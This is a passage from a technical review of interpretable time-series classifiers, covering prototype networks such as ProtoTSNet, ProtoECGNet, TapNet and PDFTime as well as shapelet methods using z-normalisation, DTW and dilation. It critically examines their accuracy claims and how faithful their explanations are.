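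The special encoder helped less than one might expect given its complexity. With an ordinary encoder and no pretraining, the network had an average rank of 2.33 among four variants, compared with 1.90 for the full design, and the difference was not significant. On EigenWorms, a dataset of worm movements, the ordinary encoder was much better, at 57.7% against 38.9%.

For ProtoTSNet, Małkus and colleagues tried prototypical parts covering 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of each series. They chose the length by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the training data for testing. On 10 of the 30 datasets, the selected length was the whole series. A prototype of that length has only one position to match, so the display marks the entire recording and gives no information about location. On these datasets, ProtoTSNet is in effect a whole-series prototype network with projection.

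On five other datasets, cross-validation chose parts covering 1% of the series. One was DuckDuckGeese, a collection of bird sounds with 1,345 channels, where ProtoTSNet had its biggest success, with 68.8% accuracy against 52.0% for Rocket, the next best method. But 1% of its 270 time steps is about three steps, and nobody can compare blocks of 1,345 channels by three steps by eye. Cross-validation selected these lengths for accuracy alone, with no reward for lengths that people can read.

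### When the strongest prototype belongs to another class

Małkus and colleagues examined individual prototypes on Libras, which contains 15 types of hand movement from Brazilian sign language. They cut the number of prototypes per class from ten to two and trained the network five times at each of three penalties on negative weights. For every test movement, they checked whether the most similar prototype belonged to the true class.

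They report that it did in 90% of cases for the median class. At the middle penalty, the figures for individual classes have a median of 88%, but the average is lower, at 81%, because a few classes did very badly. The share was 100% for three classes, but 40% for class 7 and only 8% for class 2. Displaying the single best match for a class 2 movement would therefore nearly always show an example of a different movement.

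The network could predict the correct label even when the strongest prototype came from another class. At the middle penalty, it classified 85.6% of the test movements correctly, while the strongest prototype came from the true class for 81%. If the classes are equally common in the test set, such cases made up at least 4% of the test movements.

A prototype's class is not enough to tell which prediction it supports, because the final weights can also link it positively to other classes. Suppose a movement has a similarity of 3 to a prototype of class 7 and 2.5 to a prototype of class 2. If the weights for class 2 are 1 for its own prototype and 0.4 for the other, its score is 2.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.7. If the corresponding weights for class 7 are 1 and −0.5, its score is 3 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75. The network predicts class 2, and the strongest match supports that prediction even though the matched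 prototype belongs to class 7. During training on Libras, some weights between a prototype and another class did become positive.

Removing the negative weights makes the sum easier to read but costs some accuracy.

| Penalty on negative weights | Negative weights left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Many | 88.3% |
| 0.003 | A few | 85.6% |
| 0.01 | Almost none | 85.2% |

The difference in accuracy between the weakest and strongest penalty amounts to five or six of the 180 test movements. With the usual ten prototypes per class and the weakest penalty, accuracy was 90.1%, so reducing the number of prototypes also lowered accuracy slightly.

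The stronger penalty did not solve the problem with class 2, since the share of strongest matches from the true class was stable across all three settings. That share depends on distances in the latent space, and the penalty acts only on the weights applied to them afterwards. Counting two strong matches as separate evidence can also be misleading, because for some classes both prototypes covered essentially the same fragment of the same training movement.

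### Three kinds of ECG diagnosis

Using parts of a single length is also awkward for a full ECG, because some diagnoses depend on the shape of one beat and others on the rhythm of many. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained *ProtoECGNet*, a network with three branches, on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second ECGs with 12 channels. The dataset's 71 labels include diagnoses, rhythms and descriptions of the waveform, and one recording can have several. Two physicians sorted the labels by the kind of comparison each requires.

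The rhythm branch handles 16 labels, such as atrial fibrillation, and compares whole recordings. The waveform branch handles 52 labels, such as signs of a heart attack in particular leads, using parts that last 0.94 seconds and span all 12 channels. Another branch compares whole recordings for three diffuse categories: a normal ECG, the effect of the drug digitalis, and electrolyte disturbances or drug effects. Every branch receives the complete recording.

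ProtoECGNet measures similarity by the angle between latent vectors, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) match perfectly. In the waveform branch, the encoder reduces the recording to 32 latent steps and each part covers three of them, so it has 30 possible positions. The network averages the five highest similarities, whereas ProtoTSNet uses only the highest. Averaging favours patterns that recur from beat to beat. For example, five scores of 5 average 5, while one score of 9 and four of 2 average 3.4. This could make isolated abnormal beats harder to detect, although neighbouring windows overlap, so one odd beat can raise several scores. The final model detected premature ventricular beats, which are often isolated, with an AUROC of 0.980.

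The averaging makes the display less complete as an explanation of the score. The published example for the waveform branch highlights one window in the new ECG, although five windows produced the score. For the rhythm branch, the figure highlights a single lead to guide the viewer, although the network used all 12.

### Labels that occur together

ProtoPNet's training assumes that every input has exactly one class. Sethi and colleagues relaxed the clustering term so that a recording can satisfy it by matching a prototype for any of its labels. The separation term pushes it away only from prototypes for labels it lacks. They also added a contrastive loss that acts on the prototypes themselves:

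$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\left(\frac{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}}-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(1-C_{ij})S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(1-C_{ij})}\right).$$

Here, $P$ is the number of prototypes, $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between two of them, and $C_{ij}$ measures how often their labels occur together. If 100 recordings have at least one of two labels and 30 have both, then $C_{ij}=0.3$. The loss is lower when prototypes are more similar for labels that often occur together than for labels that rarely do. This makes medical sense because different kinds of heart attack can leave similar traces. Making these prototypes similar also makes a match to any one of them less specific, because a recording close to one will tend to be close to the others.

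After training the branches, Sethi and colleagues froze them and fitted one final layer to all the similarities. The table compares the resulting model with others. Macro-AUROC gives every label equal weight, while weighted AUROC gives common labels more.

| Model | Macro-AUROC | Weighted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network without prototypes | 0.9250 | 0.9081 |
| 0.94-second parts only | 0.9091 | 0.8743 |
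| Diffuse-pattern design only | 0.9074 | 0.8916 |
| Three branches, no contrastive loss | 0.8855 | 0.8800 |
| Three branches, contrastive loss | 0.9132 | 0.9066 |

The full model performs nearly as well as the network without prototypes, and their weighted AUROCs are practically equal. Using three branches instead of short parts alone raises macro-AUROC by only 0.004. Two of the 71 labels appear in only one test recording each, and a change of 0.3 in the AUROC of either one would shift the macro average by the same amount. The advantage of three branches is clearer on weighted AUROC.

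The contrastive loss seems to help more, raising macro-AUROC by 0.028. But Sethi and colleagues ran 1,000 trials to tune the weights of all the prototype losses for the model with the contrastive loss, and used weights from an earlier study of brain recordings for the model without it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the tuning.

The final model has five prototypes for each rhythm label, 18 for each waveform label and seven for each diffuse category, or 1,037 in total. Each label's score is a weighted sum that can include all of them, although a penalty discourages weights on prototypes for other labels. Each published explanation shows only the most strongly activated prototype. The Libras results give reason to doubt that this one match accounts for most of the score.

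### What clinicians judged

Sethi and colleagues asked a cardiologist and an internist to rate every projected prototype in the final model. The doctors saw each prototype as an ordinary 12-lead ECG with its label and independently scored, from 1 to 5, how typical it was of the diagnosis and how clean the signal was.

| Reviewer | Typical of the diagnosis | Clear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 4.29 | 4.48 |
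| Internist | 3.59 | 4.73 |

These scores are good, but the evidence is limited. For typicality, the reported confidence intervals extend only about 0.07 points either side of each average, yet the two doctors differ by 0.70, so the intervals don't reflect how much another doctor's ratings might differ. Sethi and colleagues also excluded ECGs that the doctors identified as mislabelled, and they included no randomly chosen ECGs for comparison. Projection can only select recordings with the right label, so even a random choice among them might have scored well.

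The doctors saw no test recordings or predictions, so they rated only whether a prototype is a good example of its diagnosis, not whether a new ECG resembles it or whether the network's prediction depends on it. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the explanations improve doctors' trust or accuracy.

Song and colleagues, including Sethi, later ran a blinded comparison of two models. One learned its prototypes from the labels, much as ProtoECGNet does. The other, ProtoSSL, learns prototypes from unlabelled recordings and only then assigns them to diagnoses. Seven final-year medical students judged the models' explanations for 20 PTB-XL recordings with four diagnoses, and both models had classified all 20 recordings correctly.

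| | Prototypes learned from labels | ProtoSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 66.4% | 91.4% |
| Convincing match with the new ECG | 67.9% | 82.9% |
| Macro-AUROC on PTB-XL | 0.900 | 0.881 |

The reported p-value, 0.0156, is the smallest possible with seven participants, so every student must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions, even though it was the less accurate model. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels selects patterns that help classification but that people find less typical. This fits the results, and it is a reason not to treat high ratings as a sign that a network uses medically sound evidence. After further training on the labels, ProtoSSL's AUROC rose to 0.911, above the other model's. The students rated only the version without that training, so it is unknown whether its prototypes would have stayed as convincing.

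## Attentional prototypes for multivariate series

ProtoTSNet moves each prototype onto the encoding of one real piece of training data. TapNet, an earlier network for multivariate series, gives each class a single prototype, a weighted average of the encodings of all the training series in that class. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed TapNet for datasets with few labelled examples, reasoning that a classifier based on distances needs fewer labels than an ordinary deep network. However, the average doesn't correspond to any particular recording, so there is no obvious curve to show a user.

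### From channel groups to one embedding

TapNet starts by drawing random groups of channels so that its filters process different combinations, much as ProtoTSNet's channel masks do. With $m$ channels and $g$ groups, each group contains $\lfloor m\alpha/g\rfloor$ channels, where $\alpha$ controls how much the groups overlap. For six channels, three groups and $\alpha=1.5$, the groups could be (4, 5, 2), (1, 2, 6) and (3, 6, 4). Because the program draws each group separately, a given channel here has a one in eight chance of appearing in none of them.

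In a longer version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues list these settings for 28 of the 30 UEA datasets. If a dataset has only two or three channels, the formula gives one channel per group, so the groups can't capture interactions between channels, which was their purpose. Nine of the 30 datasets have single-channel groups. Even so, grouping raised accuracy on 22 datasets and lowered it on eight.

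Three convolutional layers process each group, and the network averages the output of each filter in the last layer over time. A separate recurrent layer processes all the channels. Two more layers then combine the results into an embedding of the whole series, a vector of 300 numbers. The averaging discards information about when each convolutional filter responded, so TapNet has no best-matching position to mark on a recording.

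### One prototype per class

Let $h_i$ be the embedding of training series $i$ in class $k$. An attention mechanism, here a small learned function, gives it the weight

$$a_{k,i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(w_k^\top\tanh(V_kh_i)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(w_k^\top\tanh(V_kh_j)\big)},$$

where the sum covers the training series of class $k$. Each class has its own learned matrix $V_k$ and vector $w_k$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the prototype is the weighted average

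$$c_k=\sum_i a_{k,i}h_i.$$

A new series with embedding $z$ belongs to class $k$ with probability

$$p(k)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\lVert z-c_j\rVert^2}}.$$

Training minimises $-\ln p$ for the correct class, adjusting the encoder and the attention parameters together.

For example, suppose class A has three training series, with embeddings (0, 2), (4, 0) and (4, 4) and weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its prototype is (2, 2). Class B's prototype is (7, 3), and a new series has the embedding (4, 3). The squared distances are 5 to A and 9 to B, so the probability of A is 98.2%. The last column of the table gives the probability of A if we drop one training series and rescale the other two weights, leaving the encoder unchanged.

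| Training series | Weight | Squared distance to the new series | Probability of A without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at (0, 2) | 0.50 | 17 | 99.97% |
| 2, at (4, 0) | 0.25 | 9 | 85.5% |
| 3, at (4, 4) | 0.25 | 1 | 29.1% |

### What a weight says about one decision

The attention weights depend only on the training series, so after training they are the same for every new recording. A large weight means that a training series strongly influences where the prototype lies, not that the new recording resembles that series or that the series supports the prediction. In the example, series 1 has the largest weight, but dropping it makes class A more likely. Dropping series 3, which has half that weight, changes the prediction to B.

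The weights become informative when combined with distances, because for any weighted average,

$$\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2=\sum_i a_{k,i}\lVert z-h_i\rVert^2-\sum_i a_{k,i}\lVert h_i-c_k\rVert^2.$$

The last sum is the spread of the class around its prototype and is the same for every new series. For class A, the equation gives 11 − 6 = 5. Series 1 contributes 8.5 of the 11, which counts against class A, while series 3 contributes 0.25. Listing these contributions for each class would account exactly for the distances behind a prediction, but would not explain why the encoder placed each series where it did.

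The weights can also be close to arbitrary, because if training pulls all the embeddings of a class to nearly the same point, any set of weights gives nearly the same prototype. Zhang and colleagues report that their training loss gets close to zero, which requires each training series to lie much closer to its own class's prototype than to the others. They didn't report results for a version with equal weights, so it is unclear how much the attention helps.

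### What TapNet can show a user

TapNet has no decoder, so its prototypes can't be plotted as time series. One could plot the most heavily weighted training series instead, but that series may contribute little to the prototype, which is a weighted average over the class. In a schematic example in the longer paper, a class has eight training series with weights from 0.085 to 0.189, compared with 0.125 if they were equal. CharacterTrajectories, a dataset of pen movements, has about 71 training series per class, so the average weight is about 0.014.

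Zhang and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other on a flat plot, to map the embeddings of 2,858 series from CharacterTrajectories together with the 20 prototypes. Two of the classes lay very close together, and the network confused some of their test series. The map is useful to a developer deciding where to collect more data. It is less useful for explaining a single decision, because t-SNE distorts distances and the map doesn't show which measurements determine a series's position.

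Małkus and colleagues class TapNet as non-explainable in their ProtoTSNet paper, which is fair for anyone who wants to see a pattern in a recording. TapNet's predictions depend entirely on its prototypes by design, but it provides no pattern whose resemblance or location a user could check.

### Adding unlabelled series

A second version, Semi-TapNet, also uses series without labels, usually the test set. A separate attention function for each class assigns weights to all the unlabelled series, and the prototype becomes

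$$c_k=\frac{\sum_i a_{k,i}h_i+\sum_i\tilde a_{k,i}\tilde h_i}{\sum_i a_{k,i}+\sum_i\tilde a_{k,i}},$$

where the tilde marks unlabelled series. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the denominator is always 2. The unlabelled series therefore make up half of every prototype, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand.

This makes the prototype harder to explain, because a recording can be part of the average it is compared with. If the new series at (4, 3) were the only unlabelled one, A's prototype would move halfway towards it, from (2, 2) to (3, 2.5). B's prototype would also move halfway towards it, and the probability of A would fall to 73.1%.

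Zhang and colleagues tested Semi-TapNet on five datasets. On Handwriting, which has 150 training and 850 test series, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 38.8%, or about 27 more series classified correctly. On three other datasets, one to three more series were classified correctly, and on the smallest there was no gain.

### Fifteen datasets or thirty

The published comparison covers 15 UEA datasets. TapNet came first or tied for first on 12 of them, with an average rank of 1.15 among nine methods. The longer version covers all 30 datasets. TapNet's average rank there is 3.1, which is still the best of the nine but not significantly better than the 3.57 of WEASEL+MUSE, a method that counts symbolic patterns. On the 15 datasets missing from the published comparison, TapNet came first on one and tied for first on another, where all nine methods scored 13.3%.

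Zhang and colleagues say that they excluded datasets with very long series, many channels or unbalanced splits. But they also excluded Libras, Epilepsy and RacketSports, which have short series, at most six channels and almost equal training and test sets, and they kept a traffic dataset with 963 channels. Other methods beat TapNet on all three of the excluded datasets named here. The selection therefore makes TapNet look much stronger than it does on the full archive.

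### ShapeNet selects real segments

Li, Choi and colleagues (2021) argued in *ShapeNet* that TapNet and similar networks provide little interpretability. They also used a network to embed multivariate data, but only to choose shapelets. A shapelet search on such data has to compare candidates that differ in length and come from different channels, such as a 20-step stretch of acceleration and a 50-step stretch of rotation. ShapeNet's encoder applies dilated convolutions and keeps each filter's largest output over time, which turns a candidate of any length into a fixed-length vector.

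The encoder trains without class labels. For one candidate, called the anchor, the program picks several similar candidates (positives) and several dissimilar ones (negatives), and the loss is

$$L=\log\frac{D_{AP}+\mu}{D_{AN}}+\lambda(D_{\text{pos}}+D_{\text{neg}}).$$

$D_{AP}$ and $D_{AN}$ are the average squared distances from the anchor to the positives and to the negatives. $D_{\text{pos}}$ and $D_{\text{neg}}$ are the largest squared distances within each group, so the loss also keeps each group compact. The constants $\mu$ and $\lambda$ were 0.2 and 1.

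ShapeNet then sorts the candidates into 200 clusters and takes the candidate nearest each centre. It ranks these by the size of their cluster and their distance from the other candidates chosen, and keeps the original segments of the best 50 as shapelets. The remaining steps are those of an ordinary shapelet transform. ShapeNet measures the distance from each shapelet to the same channel of a new series, and a linear classifier combines the 50 distances. Because these steps don't use the latent space, every shapelet has a known source, a position where it fits best and a visible weight.

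Because the selection does not use class labels, it can favour a common pattern that occurs in every class, which the classifier must learn to ignore. The selection still worked better than choosing shapelets at random on the four datasets for which Li, Choi and colleagues show results. Wistuba and colleagues, however, had earlier found random selection competitive.

ShapeNet was more accurate than TapNet on 20 of the 30 datasets, equal on four and less accurate on six. Its lead was sometimes tiny in absolute terms. On the atrial fibrillation dataset, it classified six of 15 recordings correctly (40.0%), while TapNet classified five correctly (33.3%).

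To illustrate the explanations, Li, Choi and colleagues used two shapelets per dataset instead of 50. On BasicMotions, a dataset of wrist-sensor recordings, one shapelet came from acceleration and the other from rotation. The rotation shapelet separated badminton from the other activities. The acceleration shapelet separated walking and running from the rest but gave similar distances for badminton and standing, probably because players often stand still while waiting for the shuttlecock.

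They also plotted the atrial fibrillation recordings by their distances to two shapelets, and reported that larger distances went with episodes that took longer to stop. The full model, with 50 shapelets, classified only one more test recording correctly than guessing would on average, so the plot is weak evidence that the shapelets capture anything medically useful.

### A whole-series score shown as a short window

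Huang, Guo and Luk (2025) returned to latent prototypes in *ProtoPGTN*. Their encoder has two transformers, one that relates all time steps to one another and one that does the same for channels. A learned gate weights the two outputs, with weights that add up to 1, and another layer compresses the combined output to a vector of 128 numbers. The network compares this vector with five prototypes per class using cosine similarity, the same angle-based measure as in ProtoECGNet. A final layer turns the similarities into class probabilities.

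Every five epochs, projection replaces each prototype with the most similar training embedding. The published rule searches the whole training set, whereas ProtoPNet searches only the prototype's own class. The loss also has no clustering or separation term.

Each projected prototype is the embedding of a whole series with all its channels, but the published explanations show only a small part of the series. One plot from ArticularyWordRecognition, a dataset of spoken words with nine channels and 144 time steps, shows a prototype as 30 steps of a single channel. Another figure marks the supposedly matching stretch of a test recording with a red box and gives similarities of about 0.96 for prototypes of the correct class and 0.10 for those of another.

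The network computes those similarities for the whole recording, never for the window, which contains 30 of the 1,296 measurements (2.3%). Huang and colleagues avoided comparing prototypes with individual stretches because doing so is slow. The box must therefore come from a separate step, and drawing it somewhere else would change neither the score nor the prediction. The plotted curve is real data, so the resemblance holds, but nothing in the model's calculation supports the claim about location.

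Skipping those comparisons saves memory on large inputs. On the bird-sound dataset with 1,345 channels, ProtoPGTN used about 1.5 gigabytes, while Huang and colleagues estimated that ProtoPLSTM, an earlier prototype network, would need more than 5 terabytes. But the prototypes reduced accuracy. Over 35 multivariate datasets, the same encoder averaged 68.3% with an ordinary classifier and 64.2% with prototypes. On Libras, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 53.9%.

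### Prototypes as running averages

PDFTime, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, has several prototypes per class but does not train them by gradient descent. They start as random vectors, with those of the same class at right angles to each other. In each update, the program computes a weighted average $\tilde p$ of the embeddings of that class in the current batch, giving more weight to those most similar to the prototype, and sets

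$$p\leftarrow\gamma p+(1-\gamma)\tilde p.$$

The value of $\gamma$ starts at 1, falls to 0.99 and then rises towards 0.999. At 0.999, a prototype keeps half of its old content after 693 updates. The encoder changes during those updates, so a finished prototype mixes embeddings from many versions of the encoder. Unlike TapNet's prototypes, PDFTime's can't be written as a list of training series and weights.

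The score for class $c$ combines the cosine similarities to its prototypes,

$$s_c=\log\sum_k e^{\cos(z,\,p_k^c)/T},$$

where a smaller $T$ makes the closest prototype count for more. Song, Zhang and colleagues describe a decision in several stages, from fine patterns to whole classes. The stages exist only during training, since predictions use just the final set of prototypes.

They also describe the prototypes as a "direct and lossless link" to the physical signals. In UWaveGestureLibrary, the dataset they used to illustrate this, each series has 945 measurements and each prototype has 128 numbers, so many different series could have the same embedding. The prototypes make the last step of the decision explicit, but the earlier steps, including a learned frequency filter, several convolutional layers and a transformer, are as opaque as in any other deep network.

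PDFTime is the most accurate of the four models on the ten UEA datasets that Song, Zhang and colleagues selected.

| Dataset | TapNet | ShapeNet | ProtoPGTN | PDFTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 35.7% | 45.1% | 13.9% | 71.3% |
| Heartbeat | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.2% | 80.0% |
| PEMS-SF (road traffic) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 52.6% | 87.8% |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 89.4% | 90.6% | 83.4% | 92.1% |
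| Average of all ten | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% | 78.3% |

The paper also reports an average of 94.6% on the 128 UCR datasets, with first place on 80, but some of the individual scores are impossible. It gives PDFTime's scores as 99.91% on Trace, which has 100 test series, and 99.88% on Lightning7, which has 73. All the experiments used a single random seed, and one run on 100 series can only give a whole-number percentage. These errors make the UCR average unreliable.

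On the ten UEA datasets, most of PDFTime's accuracy comes from its encoder. Replacing the convolutional layers with a linear layer lowered the average from 78.3% to 68.6%, while replacing the prototypes with a linear classifier lowered it only to 75.4%. Fixing $\gamma$ at 1, which kept the prototypes at their random starting points, gave an average of 76.7%. As in the earlier digit experiment with fixed random prototypes, the encoder learned to move the data towards them.

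## Matching under changes of scale, speed and length

It is hard to tell which differences between two series an encoder ignores, but we can work this out exactly for distances between raw measurements. Each distance ignores certain changes, so a plotted shapelet stands for a family of curves, and readers can't tell which curves belong to the family unless they know which distance was used.

### Amplitude and offset

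If we add up the squared differences, the pattern (0, 1, 0) lies at a distance of 4 from the stretch (0, 3, 0). Z-normalisation subtracts the mean of each stretch and divides by its standard deviation, which turns both into (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71), so the distance falls to 0. The same happens with (7, 7.5, 7), or with any other stretch that is a shifted and rescaled copy of the pattern. For stretches of length $L$ that aren't constant, the distance after z-normalisation is

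$$2L(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the pattern and the stretch. Height and level have dropped out completely, so the height at which someone plots a normalised shapelet is arbitrary.

Z-normalisation helps when amplitude depends on something irrelevant, such as how well an electrode sticks to the skin, but it hurts when the diagnosis depends on amplitude. Doctors treat unusually tall spikes in an ECG as a sign of thickened heart muscle, and a normalised match can't detect them. In the earlier example, where the two classes were bumps of height 1 and height 2, z-normalisation would make the classes identical.

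Near-flat stretches cause a different problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies noise until it looks like a pattern. After z-normalisation, the stretch (2, 2.01, 2) matches (0, 1, 0) exactly, and about 6% of three-step windows of Gaussian noise come within a squared distance of 0.1 of the same pattern. Longer patterns match noise much less often. A constant stretch has a standard deviation of zero, so software needs a special rule for it.

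Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi (2021), in *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform*, argue that whether to normalise depends on the application and cannot be decided without prior knowledge. Their method, RDST, therefore normalises each random shapelet with a set probability, 80% by default. Without any normalisation, RDST's mean accuracy rank was no better than the older shapelet transform's.

In *Castor*, Samsten and Lee (2024) compared always normalising with never normalising on 40 UCR datasets, using another method based on random shapelets. Contrary to their expectations, always normalising gave worse accuracy ranks, and normalising half of the shapelet groups worked best. Amplitude therefore seems to be informative on some of these datasets and a nuisance on others. But a mixed model is harder to interpret, because two shapelets that look the same when plotted can match different sets of curves,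 depending on whether each is normalised.

### Normalising the whole series

Some models normalise each channel once, over the whole series, and then compare short stretches by plain distance. One example is the model in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which combines shapelets with an ordinary deep network. Normalising over the whole series keeps the relative heights of different parts of a recording, but lets distant values affect a local match.

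For example, the series (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 5) both start with the bump (0, 1, 0). Normalising each whole series turns the bump into (−0.45, 2.24, −0.45) in the first and (−0.55, 0, −0.55) in the second. If the shapelet is the first version, the match score is 0 for the first series and 5.02 for the second. The scores differ only because of the value at step 6, but a plot of the best match would mark steps 1 to 3 in both series.

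### Slower and faster copies

Z-normalisation doesn't help with a change of speed. The series (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) is (0, 1, 0) at half speed, but its closest three-step window is at a squared distance of 1 from that pattern, or 3 after z-normalisation.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets one value of the pattern match several values of the series, or the reverse. A list of such matches is called a warping path. Under the standard rules, given in Tavenard's *Apprentissage statistique et séries temporelles*, the path starts by matching the first values of the pattern and the series and ends by matching their last values. Each step along the path moves forward by at most one place in either and never moves back. DTW finds the path with the smallest sum of squared differences between matched values, and Tavenard takes the square root of that sum.

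A program can find the best path without trying every path. It fills in a table with one row per pattern value and one column per series value. Each cell holds the squared difference between its row's and column's values, plus the smallest total among the cells immediately to the left, above, and above-left.

| Pattern value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
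| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-right cell holds the result, 0. Tracing the zeros back from there gives the path, which links each pattern value to two series values.

The extra flexibility makes matching slower. For a pattern of 30 steps and a series of 150, plain distance needs 30 subtractions in each of the 121 windows, while DTW has to fill in 900 cells per window.

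### What DTW ignores

Without limits on warping, DTW ignores duration. Suppose (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) represents two heartbeats. The series (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) has a gap three times as long, but its DTW distance from the first is 0 because DTW can match the two middle zeros to all six. Gee and colleagues classified preterm infants' ECGs into classes defined by heart rate, so this distance would discard the information needed for the diagnosis.

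The usual remedy is to limit the warping. In a Sakoe-Chiba band of radius $r$, a value can only match values up to $r$ steps away. For example, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) have peaks three steps apart, so their squared DTW distance is 0 with a radius of 3 but 2 with a radius of 2. The Itakura parallelogram instead limits the slope of the path. Tavenard also describes a variant that limits the path's total length. In his group's experiments on UCR datasets, nearest-neighbour classification was more accurate with this variant than with the other two constraints.

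DTW also violates the triangle inequality, which people rely on when they reason about similarity. The distance from the single-value series (0) to (1) is 1, and the distance from (1) to (1, 1, 1) is 0. But the distance from (0) to (1, 1, 1) is about 1.73, more than the sum of the other two distances. Two recordings can therefore both match a pattern well and still be far from each other, so a shared pattern is weak evidence that they are alike.

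With several channels, the designer has to choose between one warping path for all of them and a separate path for each, as the aeon tutorial explains. Separate paths ignore the timing between channels, so a pattern in which two sensors peak together would match a recording in which one peaks well before the other.

An explanation based on DTW should therefore show where the matched stretch begins and ends, which values the path linked, and how much warping the method allowed. For one channel, drawing a line from each pattern value to the values matched to it would do this. Redrawing the pattern along the path looks tidier, but it hides the change of speed, which the reader needs to judge.

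### Shapelets trained with DTW

In *Learning DTW-Shapelets for Time-Series Classification*, Shah, Grabocka and colleagues (2016) added DTW to the gradient method from 2014 because, they argued, a single shapelet learned with plain distance can't represent stretches that differ only by warping in time. They report that the new method outperformed existing ones on 11 UCR datasets and one synthetic dataset they made. Eleven datasets are a small part of the UCR archive, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence of a general gain.

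A shapelet trained this way may have an arbitrary duration as well as unfamiliar values. Both (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) match the slow bump perfectly under unrestricted DTW, so the match score does not favor either in training. A reader who sees the second plotted might wrongly conclude that the peak has to be brief.

Lods and colleagues (2017), in *Learning DTW-Preserving Shapelets*, used DTW in a different place. They keep the shapelet transform, with its row of plain distances for every series. Training then adjusts the shapelets so that distances between these rows imitate DTW distances between the original series. For series $T_i$ and $T_j$ with rows $v_i$ and $v_j$, the loss is

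$$\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{DTW}(T_i,T_j)-\beta\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert\big)^2,$$

where $\beta$ is a learned scale factor. A plot of one of these shapelets at its best match has no warping to hide. But the training uses no class labels, so it has the same drawback as ShapeNet's selection.

The imitation can't be perfect either, because ordinary distances between rows of numbers obey the triangle inequality, which DTW violates. For the three short series above, at least one of the three imitated distances must be wrong by 0.24 or more.

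In *Time Series Retrieval using DTW-Preserving Shapelets*, Carlini Sperandio, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) tested how well the rows preserve DTW's ranking of series by similarity. For each test series in 85 UCR datasets, they checked how near the top of the list its true nearest neighbour under DTW appeared. On a scale where 1 is best, 30 shapelets averaged 0.932, compared with 0.841 for a method that summarises each series by the averages of 30 pieces. The shapelets did better on 72 datasets. This is a good result for fast searching, but the test didn't measure classification accuracy.

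A later method, *CDPS*, adds constraints to this kind of training. Lee and colleagues also use DTW in INSHAPE (2026) to merge similar segments of different lengths.

### Dilated shapelets

Dilation is a cheaper way to match a slower copy. With dilation 2, the pattern (0, 1, 0) reads every other step, so it compares its values with steps 1, 3 and 5 of (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and fits them exactly. In general, a shapelet with values $s_1,\dots,s_L$ and dilation $d$ has the distance

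$$f_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big(x_{i+(j-1)d}-s_j\big)^2}$$

at starting position $i$, and it spans $(L-1)d+1$ steps. Unlike DTW, which adapts to each series, a dilated shapelet has one fixed speed. To match both the fast and the slow bump, a model needs two shapelets.

A dilated shapelet also skips everything between the steps it compares. At dilation 2, (0, 1, 0) matches (0, 9, 1, −9, 0) perfectly, although the full sequence doesn't look like a small bump. RDST's default shapelets have 11 values, and on the 150-step gun recordings their dilation can be as high as 13, so a shapelet can span 131 steps and skip 120 of them. Roughly a quarter of the shapelets on that dataset would have no dilation.

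RDST introduced the occurrence count, which is the number of positions where the distance between the shapelet and the series is below a threshold $\lambda$. For the shapelet (0, 1, 0), the series (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) both have a smallest distance of 0, but their counts are 2 and 1.

On real data, the count is harder to interpret. Guillaume and colleagues set $\lambda$ by comparing the shapelet with a training series of the same class and drawing a value between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the distances. For a shapelet without dilation on the gun data, 7 to 14 of that series' 140 windows would count as occurrences. Many of these windows could contain the same movement, shifted by one step, so a count of ten doesn't mean the pattern appeared ten times.

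In tests on 112 UCR datasets, RDST with 10,000 shapelets and a linear classifier was more accurate than the best earlier shapelet method and comparable to several leading methods of other kinds. The default settings were chosen on 40 of these datasets, but results for the other 72 were reported separately.

### Competing shapelets

Castor divides its shapelets into groups, and the shapelets in each group compete to be the best and worst fit at every time step. By default, it uses 128 groups of 16 shapelets at each level of dilation, and each shapelet has nine values. Each shapelet produces three features: the sum of its distances at the steps where it fits best, the number of steps where it fits worst, and an occurrence count like RDST's. For a 150-step series, this gives about 10,000 shapelets and 30,000 features.

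The first feature is awkward to use in explanations. A perfect fit has a distance of 0, so a shapelet that wins a time step with a perfect fit adds nothing to the feature, the same as if it had lost. A high value means that the shapelet often won without fitting well, and the value also depends on which other 15 shapelets are in the group.

Half of the groups use the differences between neighbouring values instead of the values themselves. In these groups, the pattern (0, 1, 0) means that the series stays level, rises by 1 and stays level again, so a bump in the plotted shapelet represents a step in the recording.

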